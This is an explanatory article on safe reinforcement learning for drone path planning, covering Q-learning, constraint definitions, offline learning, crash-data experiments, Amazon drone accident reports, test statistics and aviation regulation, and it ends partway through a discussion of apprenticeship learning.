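# Safe reinforcement learning for drone trajectory planning: constraints, failure costs and learning from logged flight data

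## How a drone learns to plan its path, and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers use it on unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones), often quadrotors, which have four rotors, for tasks such as landing, following a target or finding a way between obstacles. The method requires trying actions whose results are uncertain, and on a real drone a bad trial can end in a crash. To deal with this, researchers have let cheap drones crash, had programs learn from a pilot's flights, confined trials to regions from which a controller can always recover, moved trials into simulators, or trained programs only on recorded flights. How well these approaches work depends on which part of flying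 the program learns and on what "safe" means.

### Planning a path and staying in the air

Trajectory planning determines where a drone flies next and how fast, while stabilisation keeps it steady as it flies. *Aerial Inspection Behaviors via RL-based Quadrotor Control for Under-canopy Forest Environments* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual layers of a drone's software: a planner, a position controller, an attitude controller (for the airframe's tilt and heading) and a last step that divides the thrust among the motors.

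A learned policy can replace any of these layers. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the drone observes to the action it takes. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compared three types. The first commanded a velocity and left the rest to existing controllers, the second commanded total thrust and rotation rates, and the third set the thrust of each rotor. Policies that command velocity transfer easily from a simulator to a real drone because proven software controls the flight, but they leave much of the aircraft's agility unused. The policy that commanded thrust and rotation rates coped better with changed flight dynamics than the one that set each rotor's thrust, and it flew a real quadrotor at over 45 km/h.

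Drones trained by reinforcement learning may have learned very different tasks. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to plan a path between moving obstacles by choosing velocities for a Crazyflie, a quadrotor of about 30 grams. Lagos Suarez and colleagues used a classical planner with a map to find the way through a simulated forest of 200 trunks, and their learned policy only sets motor speeds. The planner has to keep each waypoint within three metres of the drone, because training flights ended when the drone strayed further than that from its target. In *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026), one learned policy picks target positions and a second turns them into thrust and tilt.

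The effect of a random trial on the aircraft also depends on the level at which the drone learns. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) simulates a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Random noise is harmless when added to the total thrust, but when added to each rotor separately, it tilts the drone past its limit of about 46 degrees within a few steps. At the planning level, the same kind of noise briefly sends a stable drone the wrong way, which matters little in an open field but a lot beside a wall.

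### A yard with a wall

Suppose a drone has to cross a yard at constant height, from a square on the west side to a gate eleven squares to the east. A brick wall stands directly south of the straight path for ten of those squares, and gusts blow from the north.

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. In the yard they look like this:

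- The state is the square the drone occupies.
- The action is a move of one square north, south, east or west.
- The transition probabilities say where the drone ends up. In 99 moves out of 100 it arrives where it aimed, and in the remaining one a gust puts it one square further south.
- The reward is −1 for an ordinary move and −500 for hitting the wall, which ends the flight. Reaching the gate also ends it, so a shorter crossing scores higher.
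- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. The learner tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and with γ = 0.98 a crash fifty moves away weighs 182 instead of 500.

Kaufmann and colleagues used the same crash penalty of 500 and discount factor of 0.98 for their simulated quadrotors. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state. If gusts cluster in time, position alone isn't enough to predict the next state, so the state has to include the wind.

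One policy flies straight east in eleven moves. Ten of them are beside the wall, with a 1% risk each, so it loses the drone in nearly 10% of flights. A better policy moves one row north first and returns south at the gate. This takes thirteen moves, but a gust on the way can only push the drone into the row beside the wall, from which it can move north again.

A learner that knows nothing of the wall or the wind can find the better policy by Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, an estimate of the total future reward after taking that action. Following each move it corrects one entry:

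$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new square, and α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The max term is the highest table entry for the new square. It spreads the effect of a crash or of reaching the gate backwards through the table, one square at a time.

Suppose every entry starts at 0, α = 0.5, and the drone always takes the action with the highest entry. On its first visit to a square beside the wall, all four actions are equal, so it picks one at random, say east. The entry for east falls to 0.5 × (−1 + 0.98 × 0) = −0.5. On the next visit, the three untried actions rank above east because their entries are still 0, although one of them leads into the wall. By the fourth visit at the latest, the drone has flown south into the wall. The entry for south drops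 to −250, and the drone avoids that action in that square from then on. But the next square along has its own entry for south, which is still 0. A neural network in place of the table can generalize from one crash to similar squares, but it still needs that first crash or some substitute for it.

Lower starting values don't remove the problem. If every entry starts at −500, as bad as a crash, the drone sticks to the first harmless move it finds, and only deliberate exploration will find a better route. In the simplest form, ε-greedy exploration, the drone takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. With ε at 10% and four actions, it randomly picks "south" on 2.5% of its moves. Over ten squares beside the wall, this gives a 22% chance per flight of steering into the wall, even when the table already rates that move correctly. Bista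 notes that the proof that Q-learning reaches the correct values assumes sufficient exploration. For a table, this means trying every action in every state repeatedly, including "south" beside the wall.

A drone learning from reward alone can therefore find out about the wall only after hitting it. To avoid the collision, it needs outside help in the form of a map, a pilot's flights, or a restricted list of actions. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) has a learner control a hovering quadcopter by choosing only from a finite library of controllers. Each controller is certified in advance to keep the aircraft inside a prescribed set of states, so even a random choice from the library is safe, provided the model used for certification fits the real aircraft.

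### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formal ways to write a safety requirement. Much of the disagreement over whether a drone is safe concerns three of the ideas in that list. Suppose the owner of the yard forbids the squares beside the wall and assigns a cost of 1 to every move that ends in one of them.

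The mildest requirement limits the average cost per flight. The learning problem of maximising reward under such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Another requirement limits the probability that a flight contains any violation, however brief. The strictest allows no violation at any step of any flight.

Suppose two policies each fly a drone 1,000 times. Under policy A, the drone avoids the forbidden squares in 990 flights, but in the other ten a gust carries it into them and it stays for eight moves. Under policy B, the drone enters forbidden squares in 80 flights, for one move each time, so both policies result in 80 forbidden moves.

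| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 0.1 per flight | 0.08, passes | 0.08, passes |
| Violation in at most 2% of flights | 1%, passes | 8%, fails |
| No violation at any step | fails | fails |

Under the average-cost definition, a paper would correctly report that Policy A satisfied its safety constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that its constraint applies to expected cost and does not guarantee that every trajectory stays within the limit.

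The probability of at least one violation in a flight is never larger than the expected number of violations. For policy A, these are 0.01 and 0.08. An operator who wants at most 2% of flights to fail can therefore guarantee this by requiring an average of at most 0.02 violations per flight. But that requirement rules out policy A, which fails in only 1% of flights. Mestres and colleagues prove more generally that a suitably chosen limit on the average implies the limit on the probability, and they point out that the two limits are still not equivalent. The average and the probability are equal if a violation ends the flight, since no flight can then contain more than one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this to turn a limit on the probability of failure into a limit on expected cost. For crashes, the average is therefore the crash rate. The average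 and the probability can differ for near misses, speeding and excursions into forbidden space, because the drone flies on afterward.

Wachi and colleagues describe training directly on the probability that a whole flight is safe as quite challenging, and say that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues set out a theory that covers direct training, but in their experiments learning tended to stall when the cost recorded only whether the whole flight was safe, possibly because that signal is so sparse. They trained with a smoothed cost at each step instead.

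Test flights can estimate the average and the probability, but they can't prove that no violation will ever happen. Even after 1,000 flights in a row without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330 flights, at 95% confidence. Proving that violations will never happen requires a model of the aircraft and an assumed limit on gust strength, because no policy can prevent violations if gusts can be arbitrarily strong. A count of violations also doesn't show how severe each one is, in money or injuries.

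### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Any of these requirements can apply to the finished policy alone or to every training flight as well. The ε-greedy learner in the yard may collide dozens of times in training and still end up with a policy that never touches the wall once its random moves are turned off. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets the stricter standard, requiring every policy the learner executes to meet the cost limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* calls for safety in both training and deployment, and allows for a training budget that can include a maximum number of unsafe trajectories.

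Most crashes during training happen in simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues call training on the real platform "impractical or even impossible" because the learner needs so many trials, and they ran 50 simulated drones in parallel. They also cite an earlier hovering policy for the Crazyflie, trained without simulated data, that flew for six seconds before crashing.

Mestres and colleagues report the share of training episodes with at least one violation and show that their method keeps it low throughout training. Those episodes were simulated, so a violation broke nothing, and the real Crazyflie flew only the finished policy. The low rate is therefore better read as evidence that the method might one day train on hardware. Their theorem also supports that possibility. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin. This margin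 shrinks as the learner gathers more trial flights per update and as its estimates become less biased. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of trial flights and the size of each update.

### Learning from new flights and from recorded ones

In online learning, the policy's own actions, in flight or in a simulator, produce the data used to improve it. This is risky, but if the table overrates an action, the drone soon takes that action and the result corrects the estimate.

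Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions, without new trials. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The pilot, controller or earlier policy that chose the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy. The training itself cannot cause a crash, but the recorded flights had to be flown or simulated first. *Diffusion Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Energy-Efficient UAV-Assisted Wireless Networks* (2026), for example, uses roughly 30,000 transitions from the memory of an online learner, including early exploratory flights. In *A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs*, Sönmez, Rutherford and Valavanis (2024) use "offline" more loosely for any training that stops before the drone goes into service, including trial and error in a simulator.

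The main difficulty of offline learning is distribution shift, the mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those the new policy encounters or chooses. The mismatch in states arises when a gust or a small error carries the drone to a square the pilot never visited. The policy has no data there, so its next move may take it further from the recorded squares. The mismatch in actions can make an untried action look better than the recorded ones. Suppose the log for the yard comes from a careful pilot who sometimes flew in the row beside the wall but never hit it. Q-learning on this log leaves the entry for "south" in those squares at its starting value of 0, while every recorded action has a negative entry. The max term therefore selects the 0 when updating the squares one row further north. From one of those squares, with the gate ten moves away, the safe route is worth about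 −9, but a step south is valued at −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1. The finished policy heads for the wall and flies into it. An online learner would make this mistake once in each square and correct it. Offline methods have to prevent it in advance, either by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or by lowering the estimated value of actions that are not in the log.

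## The drone that was crashed 11,500 times, and what a crash costs

The careful pilot in the yard never hit the wall, so the log contains no evidence that flying south is a mistake. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) collected that kind of evidence with a small real drone. They flew it into indoor obstacles 11,500 times at Carnegie Mellon University and used the recordings to train a policy to steer around obstacles.

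Other researchers had trained drones to imitate human pilots. Gandhi and colleagues objected that pilots avoid obstacles when they can, so their flights contain almost no failures, and a policy trained on them copes badly once it leaves the paths the pilots took. Data from flights with a safety filter, which replaces dangerous commands before the drone executes them, can have the same gap. Gandhi and colleagues also doubted simulators. They argued that an empty corridor looks similar enough in simulation and in reality for a drone to steer by its perspective lines, but that a simulated cluttered room differs much more from a real one.

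### Flying straight until something stops the drone

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby quadrotor with a built-in camera and an accelerometer. A protective hull kept the rotors clear of whatever it hit, and a second small camera helped it to find its position. Data collection went like this:

1. The researchers put the drone at a random spot in a room, and it took off.
2. It picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something.
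3. It flew back to its starting point, locating itself from camera images, and picked another direction.
4. This went on until the drone had a collision from which it couldn't recover. After a set number of crashes, the team moved to a new environment.

The drone flew in random straight lines, so it crashed often and into a wider mix of objects than if a person or an autopilot had steered it. A person would have chosen targets by intuition, and an autopilot that builds a map as it flies would have crashed rarely, mostly where its mapping failed. The 11,500 collisions took more than 40 flying hours in 20 indoor environments, or roughly one every 13 seconds.

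The accelerometer registers the jolt of an impact, so software could cut each recording at that moment, and nobody had to watch the videos to label them. The researchers labelled a fixed number of frames from the start of each flight as places to go forward, and a fixed number from the end as places not to. They threw away the middle of the flight, where the right label is less clear. They then used these pictures to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, to estimate the probability that flying straight ahead is a good idea.

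To steer the drone, the software runs the network on the whole camera picture, on its left part and on its right part, and uses the three probabilities as scores. If the whole picture scores above a threshold, the drone flies forward and turns towards the side with the higher score, turning faster when the difference is larger. If the whole picture scores below the threshold, the drone stops and rotates towards the higher-scoring side until the view ahead scores well again. The policy covers only the part of trajectory planning that avoids obstacles, and doesn't guide the drone to a destination.

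The drone gathered its data by trial and error, but the network was trained by supervised learning, meaning that it learned to reproduce labels attached to examples and did not estimate future reward. Gandhi and colleagues decided in advance how many frames before an impact count as dangerous, whereas Q-learning would have traced a crash back to earlier moves. They also wrote the turning rule by hand. The second stage of data collection was closer to reinforcement learning, because the trained policy flew the drone and gathered further crashes, which now happened only where the policy failed. Gandhi and colleagues ruled out deep reinforcement learning because it needs on the order of a million examples, although their own 40 hours of flying, at ten decisions per second, would have contained 1.4 million.

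### How far it got

Gandhi and colleagues tested the policy in six places, with five flights from different starting positions in each, and compared it with three alternatives. The first flew straight in the best direction for each starting point. The second steered using distances estimated from the camera picture by a network trained on about 220,000 indoor depth images. The third was a group of people with a joystick, who saw only the drone's camera picture and had a practice flight first. A flight ended when the drone collided with something or began to circle on the spot.

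| Average distance before collision (metres) | Straight line | Depth-based | Crash-trained | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Wean Hall (right-angled turns) | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

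The crash-trained policy flew about two to nine times as far as the depth-based one. The gap was widest at the glass door, because depth estimates tend to place transparent obstacles too far away, while the crash recordings included collisions with glass. The crash-trained policy also did better than the human participants in the hallway, a two-metre-wide dead end where the drone has to turn round and fly back, both with and without added chairs. The participants flew further in the other four places, including three times as far at the glass door and in Wean Hall.

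Gandhi and colleagues flew only five flights per place and report averages without their spread, so the 20-metre lead in the hallway could be luck. Two of the six places had appeared in the training data, but that probably didn't inflate the results much, since the policy's two longest distances came from places that weren't in the data.

A bigger weakness is that the paper calls crash data "crucial" for learning to navigate without comparing against a method that learned from a pilot's flights. The depth-based method differs from the crash-trained one in its training pictures, what its network estimates and how it steers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the crashes. A fairer test would have trained the same network to copy a pilot over the same number of flying hours. The human results also weaken the premise that pilots supply no failures, since participants who saw only the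 camera picture collided after two to three and a half minutes on average. Still, they crashed at about a tenth of the collecting drone's rate or less, and a pilot who can see the drone directly would presumably crash less often.

### Cheap crashes and expensive ones

The experiment was affordable because the hulls were cheap and easy to replace. Gandhi and colleagues called the cost of a catastrophic failure "negligible", but that doesn't count staff time. The drone's battery lasted five minutes, so 40 hours of flying took about 480 charges.

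Researchers can also collect crashes from other people's videos instead of crashing their own drones. For *FPV-CRASH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut 526 crash clips from about 40 YouTube compilations, with a median of seven seconds of flight before the impact. They had no accelerometer data, so a person marked the moment of each crash by eye. A second person marked 53 of the clips again, and the two agreed to within half a second on 86% of them. The clips were used to train a model that finds the moment of impact in a recorded video. They could probably also train a classifier like the one from Carnegie Mellon, but they are a poor basis for offline reinforcement learning because they don't include the pilot's commands, which are needed as the action in each transition.

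Injury is the first concern with a larger drone. The *Final Rule on Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2020), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets limits for small drones that fly over people. Its lightest category is for drones under 0.55 pounds (250 grams). Any injury a heavier drone causes must be less severe than one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy on impact. The limit rises to 25 foot-pounds if the operator accepts tighter restrictions, including a ban on flights over open-air crowds. None of these drones may have exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. A drone that doesn't meet these limits needs an airworthiness certificate to fly over people.

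A foot-pound is the energy a one-pound weight gains by falling one foot. Ignoring air resistance, a 30-gram Crazyflie would have to fall about 50 metres to reach 11 foot-pounds. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which weighs up to 82 pounds, would reach that energy after falling about four centimetres.

Energy alone is a rough guide to harm, because a drone that bends or breaks on impact transfers less of it than a rigid object would. A study for the FAA, quoted in TV Technology's *FAA Report Examines Drone-Human Impact*, linked blunt-force trauma to the drone's kinetic energy at top speed, penetrating wounds to energy density, and cuts to rotor diameter. In follow-up work, researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville found that older fatality data greatly overstated the danger from small, flexible drones. They therefore planned to judge the risk of concussion and neck injury from measured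 accelerations, according to *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation Phase II*, a project outline from the research group ASSURE.

A small drone can do serious harm. At a light show in Orlando in December 2024, a 2.18-pound drone seriously injured a child when it hit the child in the face and chest. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the operator had not sent the file with the final flight paths to the 500 drones, and the show was rotated by seven degrees, which brought its boundary too close to the audience. The accident didn't involve learning, but a learning program that sent a drone into a crowd could cause the same injury.

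Damage to the aircraft and lost test time are more common. In February 2025, Amazon tested how an MK30 would react if its delivery spot was blocked and another drone flew overhead. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and struck a cart that testers had placed as an obstacle. It came to rest on the ground, then rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) lists 75 flight hours on the airframe and substantial damage to the fuselage and wing struts. Nobody was hurt. Two months earlier, two MK30s had fallen from about 200 feet during tests, four minutes apart. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), Amazon paused its experimental flights soon afterwards but denied that the crashes were the "primary reason".

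Outside a test range, a crash also affects third parties. On 1 October 2025, in calm, clear weather, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. A copy of the official record, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), gives the sequence of events. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstructions at about 06:58 and found none. Between 07:30 and 08:00, workers put up a mobile crane that reached about 197 feet, under a route planned at about 200 feet. The first drone hit it at 09:49. The crane operator stopped work and was looking into the impact when the second drone hit at 09:58. The companion record, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), describes this second collision.

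Both aircraft suffered substantial damage, and a battery caught fire on the ground. The crane had no structural damage, but its crew lost some working time lowering it for an inspection. Medical staff checked one person for smoke inhalation, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon delivery drones crash into a crane in Arizona, feds investigating*. Amazon suspended its Arizona deliveries and planned to resume them two days after the collisions, Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*.

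The NTSB's record lists no probable cause, and nothing in it suggests that the drones were learning in flight. Amazon reviewed the crash, found no fault in the drones or their technology, and promised to change its procedures, according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The obstacle survey was almost three hours old when the first drone hit the crane. Logged flights go out of date in the same way. A policy trained on every earlier delivery along that route would have had no record of the crane, so it would have needed to detect an unfamiliar obstacle during flight.

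### A training run, counted in flights

We can use the figure of a million examples to estimate how often a real drone would crash during reinforcement learning. At ten decisions per second, a million decisions take 100,000 seconds, which is about 28 flying hours, or 83 flights of 20 minutes each. If 5% of flights end in a crash, the team should expect about four crashes and has only a 1.4% chance of finishing without any.

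Even a 5% crash rate is hard for a learner to achieve. Each 20-minute flight contains 12,000 decisions, so at most about one decision in 234,000 can lead to a crash, while the ε-greedy learner in the yard took a random action on about one move in ten. In practice, the crash rate wouldn't be constant. An untrained policy crashes more often than a trained one, so many of the crashes would come in the first few flights.

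The number of crashes also depends on which part of flying the drone learns, and for the same number of decisions it is highest when the drone learns where to go. A policy that sets thrust and rotation rates 100 times per second makes a million decisions in less than three hours. A planner that chooses a new waypoint once per second needs 278 hours, or 833 flights, and would crash about 42 times if 5% of flights again ended in a crash. Planners may need fewer decisions to learn, though, since each decision covers more of the flight.

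The expected cost of these crashes is the number of flights, times the chance of a crash on each flight, times the average cost of a crash. At Carnegie Mellon the chance was close to certainty and the average cost was close to zero. For a team with a single large test aircraft, four crashes that each ground it for two weeks would add eight weeks to 28 hours of flying. Using several drones at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the expected number of crashes. The average cost is also a poor guide to the worst case, because most of these crashes would break only the drone, while one that injures a bystander could end the project.

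### How much a clean record proves

Even if the 83 flights all end safely, they don't prove that the drone is safe. A drone that crashes on 3% of its flights would still have an 8% chance of completing 83 flights without a crash.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" for this situation. If a drone crashes with probability p on each flight, the chance of n flights in a row without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

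$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 83 flights and no crashes, the test rules out crash rates above about 3.6% with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have produced a crash-free record less than 5% of the time. The table gives the number of crash-free flights a team needs to rule out a particular rate.

| Crash rate to rule out | Flights without a crash | Flying time at 20 minutes each |
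|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 100,000 hours |

If one of the n flights ends in a crash, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a team would need about 4,700 flights instead of 3,000 to rule out a crash rate above 0.1%.

The rule of three assumes that every flight carries the same risk and that one flight's outcome doesn't depend on another's. These assumptions can fail, as Amazon's crashes show. According to Claims Journal, the two test drones that fell in December 2024 measured distance with lidar, a laser sensor, and a software update had made its readings more vulnerable to rain. Both drones' software wrongly registered a landing and cut power to the propellers in mid-air. The NTSB's record of one of those crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable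 cause as an improper altitude indication from the update. Thousands of flights in dry weather would not have exposed this fault, and once it rained, two aircraft failed within minutes. The drones that hit the crane also shared a cause, a route past an obstacle that Amazon hadn't recorded. A team that wants to apply the rule has to count only flights in the weather and surroundings it cares about, and restart the count after every software change that could affect safety.

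When a drone learns as it flies, its policy changes with each update, so its training flights come from many different policies. Even a perfect training record therefore doesn't establish a crash rate for the final policy. The team has to freeze that policy and test it in separate flights, in addition to the 83.

### Regulators and aircraft that keep learning

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, makes much the same distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024. "Learned AI" stays fixed in operation, while "learning AI" continues to change. A manufacturer can assess a fixed system before it enters service, and may use data from flights in service to train a better version if it assesses each new version before release. The FAA considers it impossible to approve every version of a system that changes as it flies, so any safety case has to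 cover the learning process itself. The agency treats this as a matter for research. It warns that such a system could adapt in ways that make it worse, and it expects that new regulations may be necessary, for instance to require constant monitoring or repeated certification.

The FAA's two terms do not correspond to online and offline learning. A policy counts as learned AI if its developers freeze it before delivery, whether it learned by trial and error in a simulator or by offline reinforcement learning on a company's flight logs. Learning from logs therefore fits the FAA's approach well, but the need to assess each version limits how often a company can retrain.

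The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is only now extending its guidance to reinforcement learning. Its first proposal for AI rules, published in November 2025, covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) then drafted an extension of its separate technical guidance to cover reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The draft also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA doesn't mention systems that keep learning in service in its announcement, and guidance on reinforcement learning may not apply to them, since a developer can train a policy with reinforcement learning and then freeze it. Certification remains uncertain even for frozen systems, according to *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine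 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024.

The FAA accepts more risk in research flights and drone operations than in scheduled passenger service, and it regards small uncrewed aircraft as ideal for gaining early experience with AI. It suggests that on these aircraft, a system whose failure could lead to loss of control may need to meet only level D, the second lowest of aviation's five levels of rigour for software.

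## The Stanford helicopters that learned from a pilot's flights

Gandhi and colleagues could fly a drone into walls because its hull was cheap to replace. A team at Stanford University worked with radio-controlled helicopters that weighed about 13 pounds and had rotor blades 72 centimetres long. A helicopter of that weight reaches the FAA's limit of 11 foot-pounds after falling about 26 centimetres. Helicopters also crash easily because they tip over when left alone, according to the team's pilot, quoted in *Helicopters Learn to Fly Themselves by Studying an Expert Pilot* (Strickland, 2008).

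In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) argued that a pilot's recorded flights can replace deliberate exploration for aircraft like these. Other researchers had used demonstrations to speed up learning, but without formal guarantees. Abbeel and Ng gave the first full argument, proving that their method ends in a policy about as good as the pilot's. Unlike offline reinforcement learning, apprenticeship learning, as they called this setting, has the helicopter make new flights, and on each one it flies the policy that currently looks best.

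### Why E3 would crash a helicopter

Abbeel and Ng were arguing against E3, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, had designed this algorithm to learn a near-optimal policy in any Markov decision process with a finite number of states. They proved that the number of actions it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the task, which means as a fixed power and not exponentially. E3 builds up a model of the transition probabilities as follows:

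1. In a state it doesn't know yet, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. Once it has tried every action in a state a set number of times, that state counts as known.
3. On reaching a known state, it computes two policies from its model. One earns as much reward as it can within the known states. The other is the policy most likely to get out of them, because this second computation gives the maximum reward for reaching an unknown state and nothing for staying in known ones.
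4. If the first policy comes close to the best achievable reward, the learner uses it. Otherwise it uses the second policy and explores.

In the yard, the first rule alone would wreck many drones. If a square counts as known after 100 tries of each action, the drone has to fly south into the wall 100 times from each of the ten squares beside it, which makes 1,000 collisions. E3 can stop before every square is known, but it treats "south" like any other action wherever it explores. The number of tries in Kearns and Singh's proof also rises with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of squares multiplies it by 16.

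Kearns and Singh counted the actions and computing time E3 needed to learn, but not the damage it might do. They pointed out that a learner judged on its average reward can recover from "youthful mistakes" because later successes dilute them, but a helicopter destroyed on its first flight has no later successes. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues wrote in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006) that E3's exploration policies aren't designed to fly well and would therefore "invariably lead to crashes".

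The Stanford team's first crash happened during exploration, while a human pilot was flying. Abbeel and Ng write in a footnote that the pilot was moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges to explore the boundaries of the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. They add in a second footnote that none of the many dozens of learned policies they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth in this way, but they don't say that none of them crashed. The phrase "first crash" suggests that there were others, which the paper doesn't describe.

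### Record, model, fly, repeat

The method of Abbeel and Ng is a loop:

1. A pilot, the "teacher", flies the task several times. The team records the states and control inputs, and the average total reward of these flights becomes the standard to reach.
2. Software fits a dynamics model to all recordings so far. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal in this model.
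4. The helicopter flies this policy several times. If its average reward comes within a small margin of the pilot's, the loop ends. If not, the new recordings join the old ones and the loop returns to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng note that engineers already work much like this. When a controller works in a simulator but fails in reality, they adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure. The loop automates this adjustment by adding the failed flight to the training data.

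The theorem covers two kinds of system. The first has a finite number of states, like the yard. The second has continuous states, and its next state is a linear function of the control inputs and chosen features of the current state, plus random noise. An earlier Stanford helicopter model was of the second kind. In both cases, Abbeel and Ng assume that everything about the task except the dynamics is known, including the reward. If the pilot provides enough demonstrations and each policy gets enough test flights, then with high probability the final policy's expected reward is at most a chosen tolerance α below the pilot's, and the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the problem.

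### How far a wrong model can mislead

The proof rests on a result called the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's score in the model and its score in reality. Kearns and Singh had proved a version of it for E3. In Abbeel and Ng's version, the bound is

$$|U_M(\pi) - U_{\hat M}(\pi)| \le H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the real system and M̂ is the model, which differs from M only in its transition probabilities.
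- π is the policy, and U is its expected total reward over one flight.
- H is the number of steps in a flight.
- Rmax is the largest reward for a single step. Rewards can't be negative.
- ε is the model's largest error on a chosen set of well-modelled state-action pairs. For any outcome of such a pair, the probability in the model differs from the real one by at most ε.
- η is the largest allowed probability that a real flight under π leaves this set at some point.

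The first term covers errors inside the set. At each step, the modelled flight diverges from the real one with probability at most ε, so the probability over the whole flight is at most Hε. Diverging can change the score by at most HRmax. The second term covers flights that leave the set, which happens with probability at most η. The model may be completely wrong about those flights.

For a flight of 50 steps with a maximum reward of 1 per step, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the first term is 50² × 0.0001 = 0.25 and the second is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. The model's score for the policy is therefore off by at most 0.30, out of a maximum of about 50.

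The model only has to be accurate in the states the policy is likely to reach. If the helicopter is supposed to hover, the model can be very wrong about vertical dives, so nobody has to fly one to collect data. For the same reason, recordings of a pilot can be enough to evaluate the pilot's own way of flying.

The bound weakens quickly on longer flights, because its first term grows with the square of H. One of the team's later manoeuvres lasted 80 seconds at ten commands per second, or 800 steps. With the same ε and η, the possible error is 64.8 out of about 800, or 8% of the maximum instead of 0.6%. An ε as small as 0.0001 can also require a lot of data. In the yard, where a gust strikes on one move in 100, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.0001 takes about a million tries of the same move from the same square. A model based on physics needs far less data, because every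 moment of flight helps to estimate the same few coefficients.

### Why the failed tests run out

Suppose the loop produces a policy that does clearly worse than the pilot in reality. The pilot's recordings make the model accurate for the pilot's way of flying, so the model's score for the pilot is about right. The optimiser could have chosen the pilot's policy in step 3, so the policy it chose must score about as well or better in the model. The model's score for the new policy is therefore too high.

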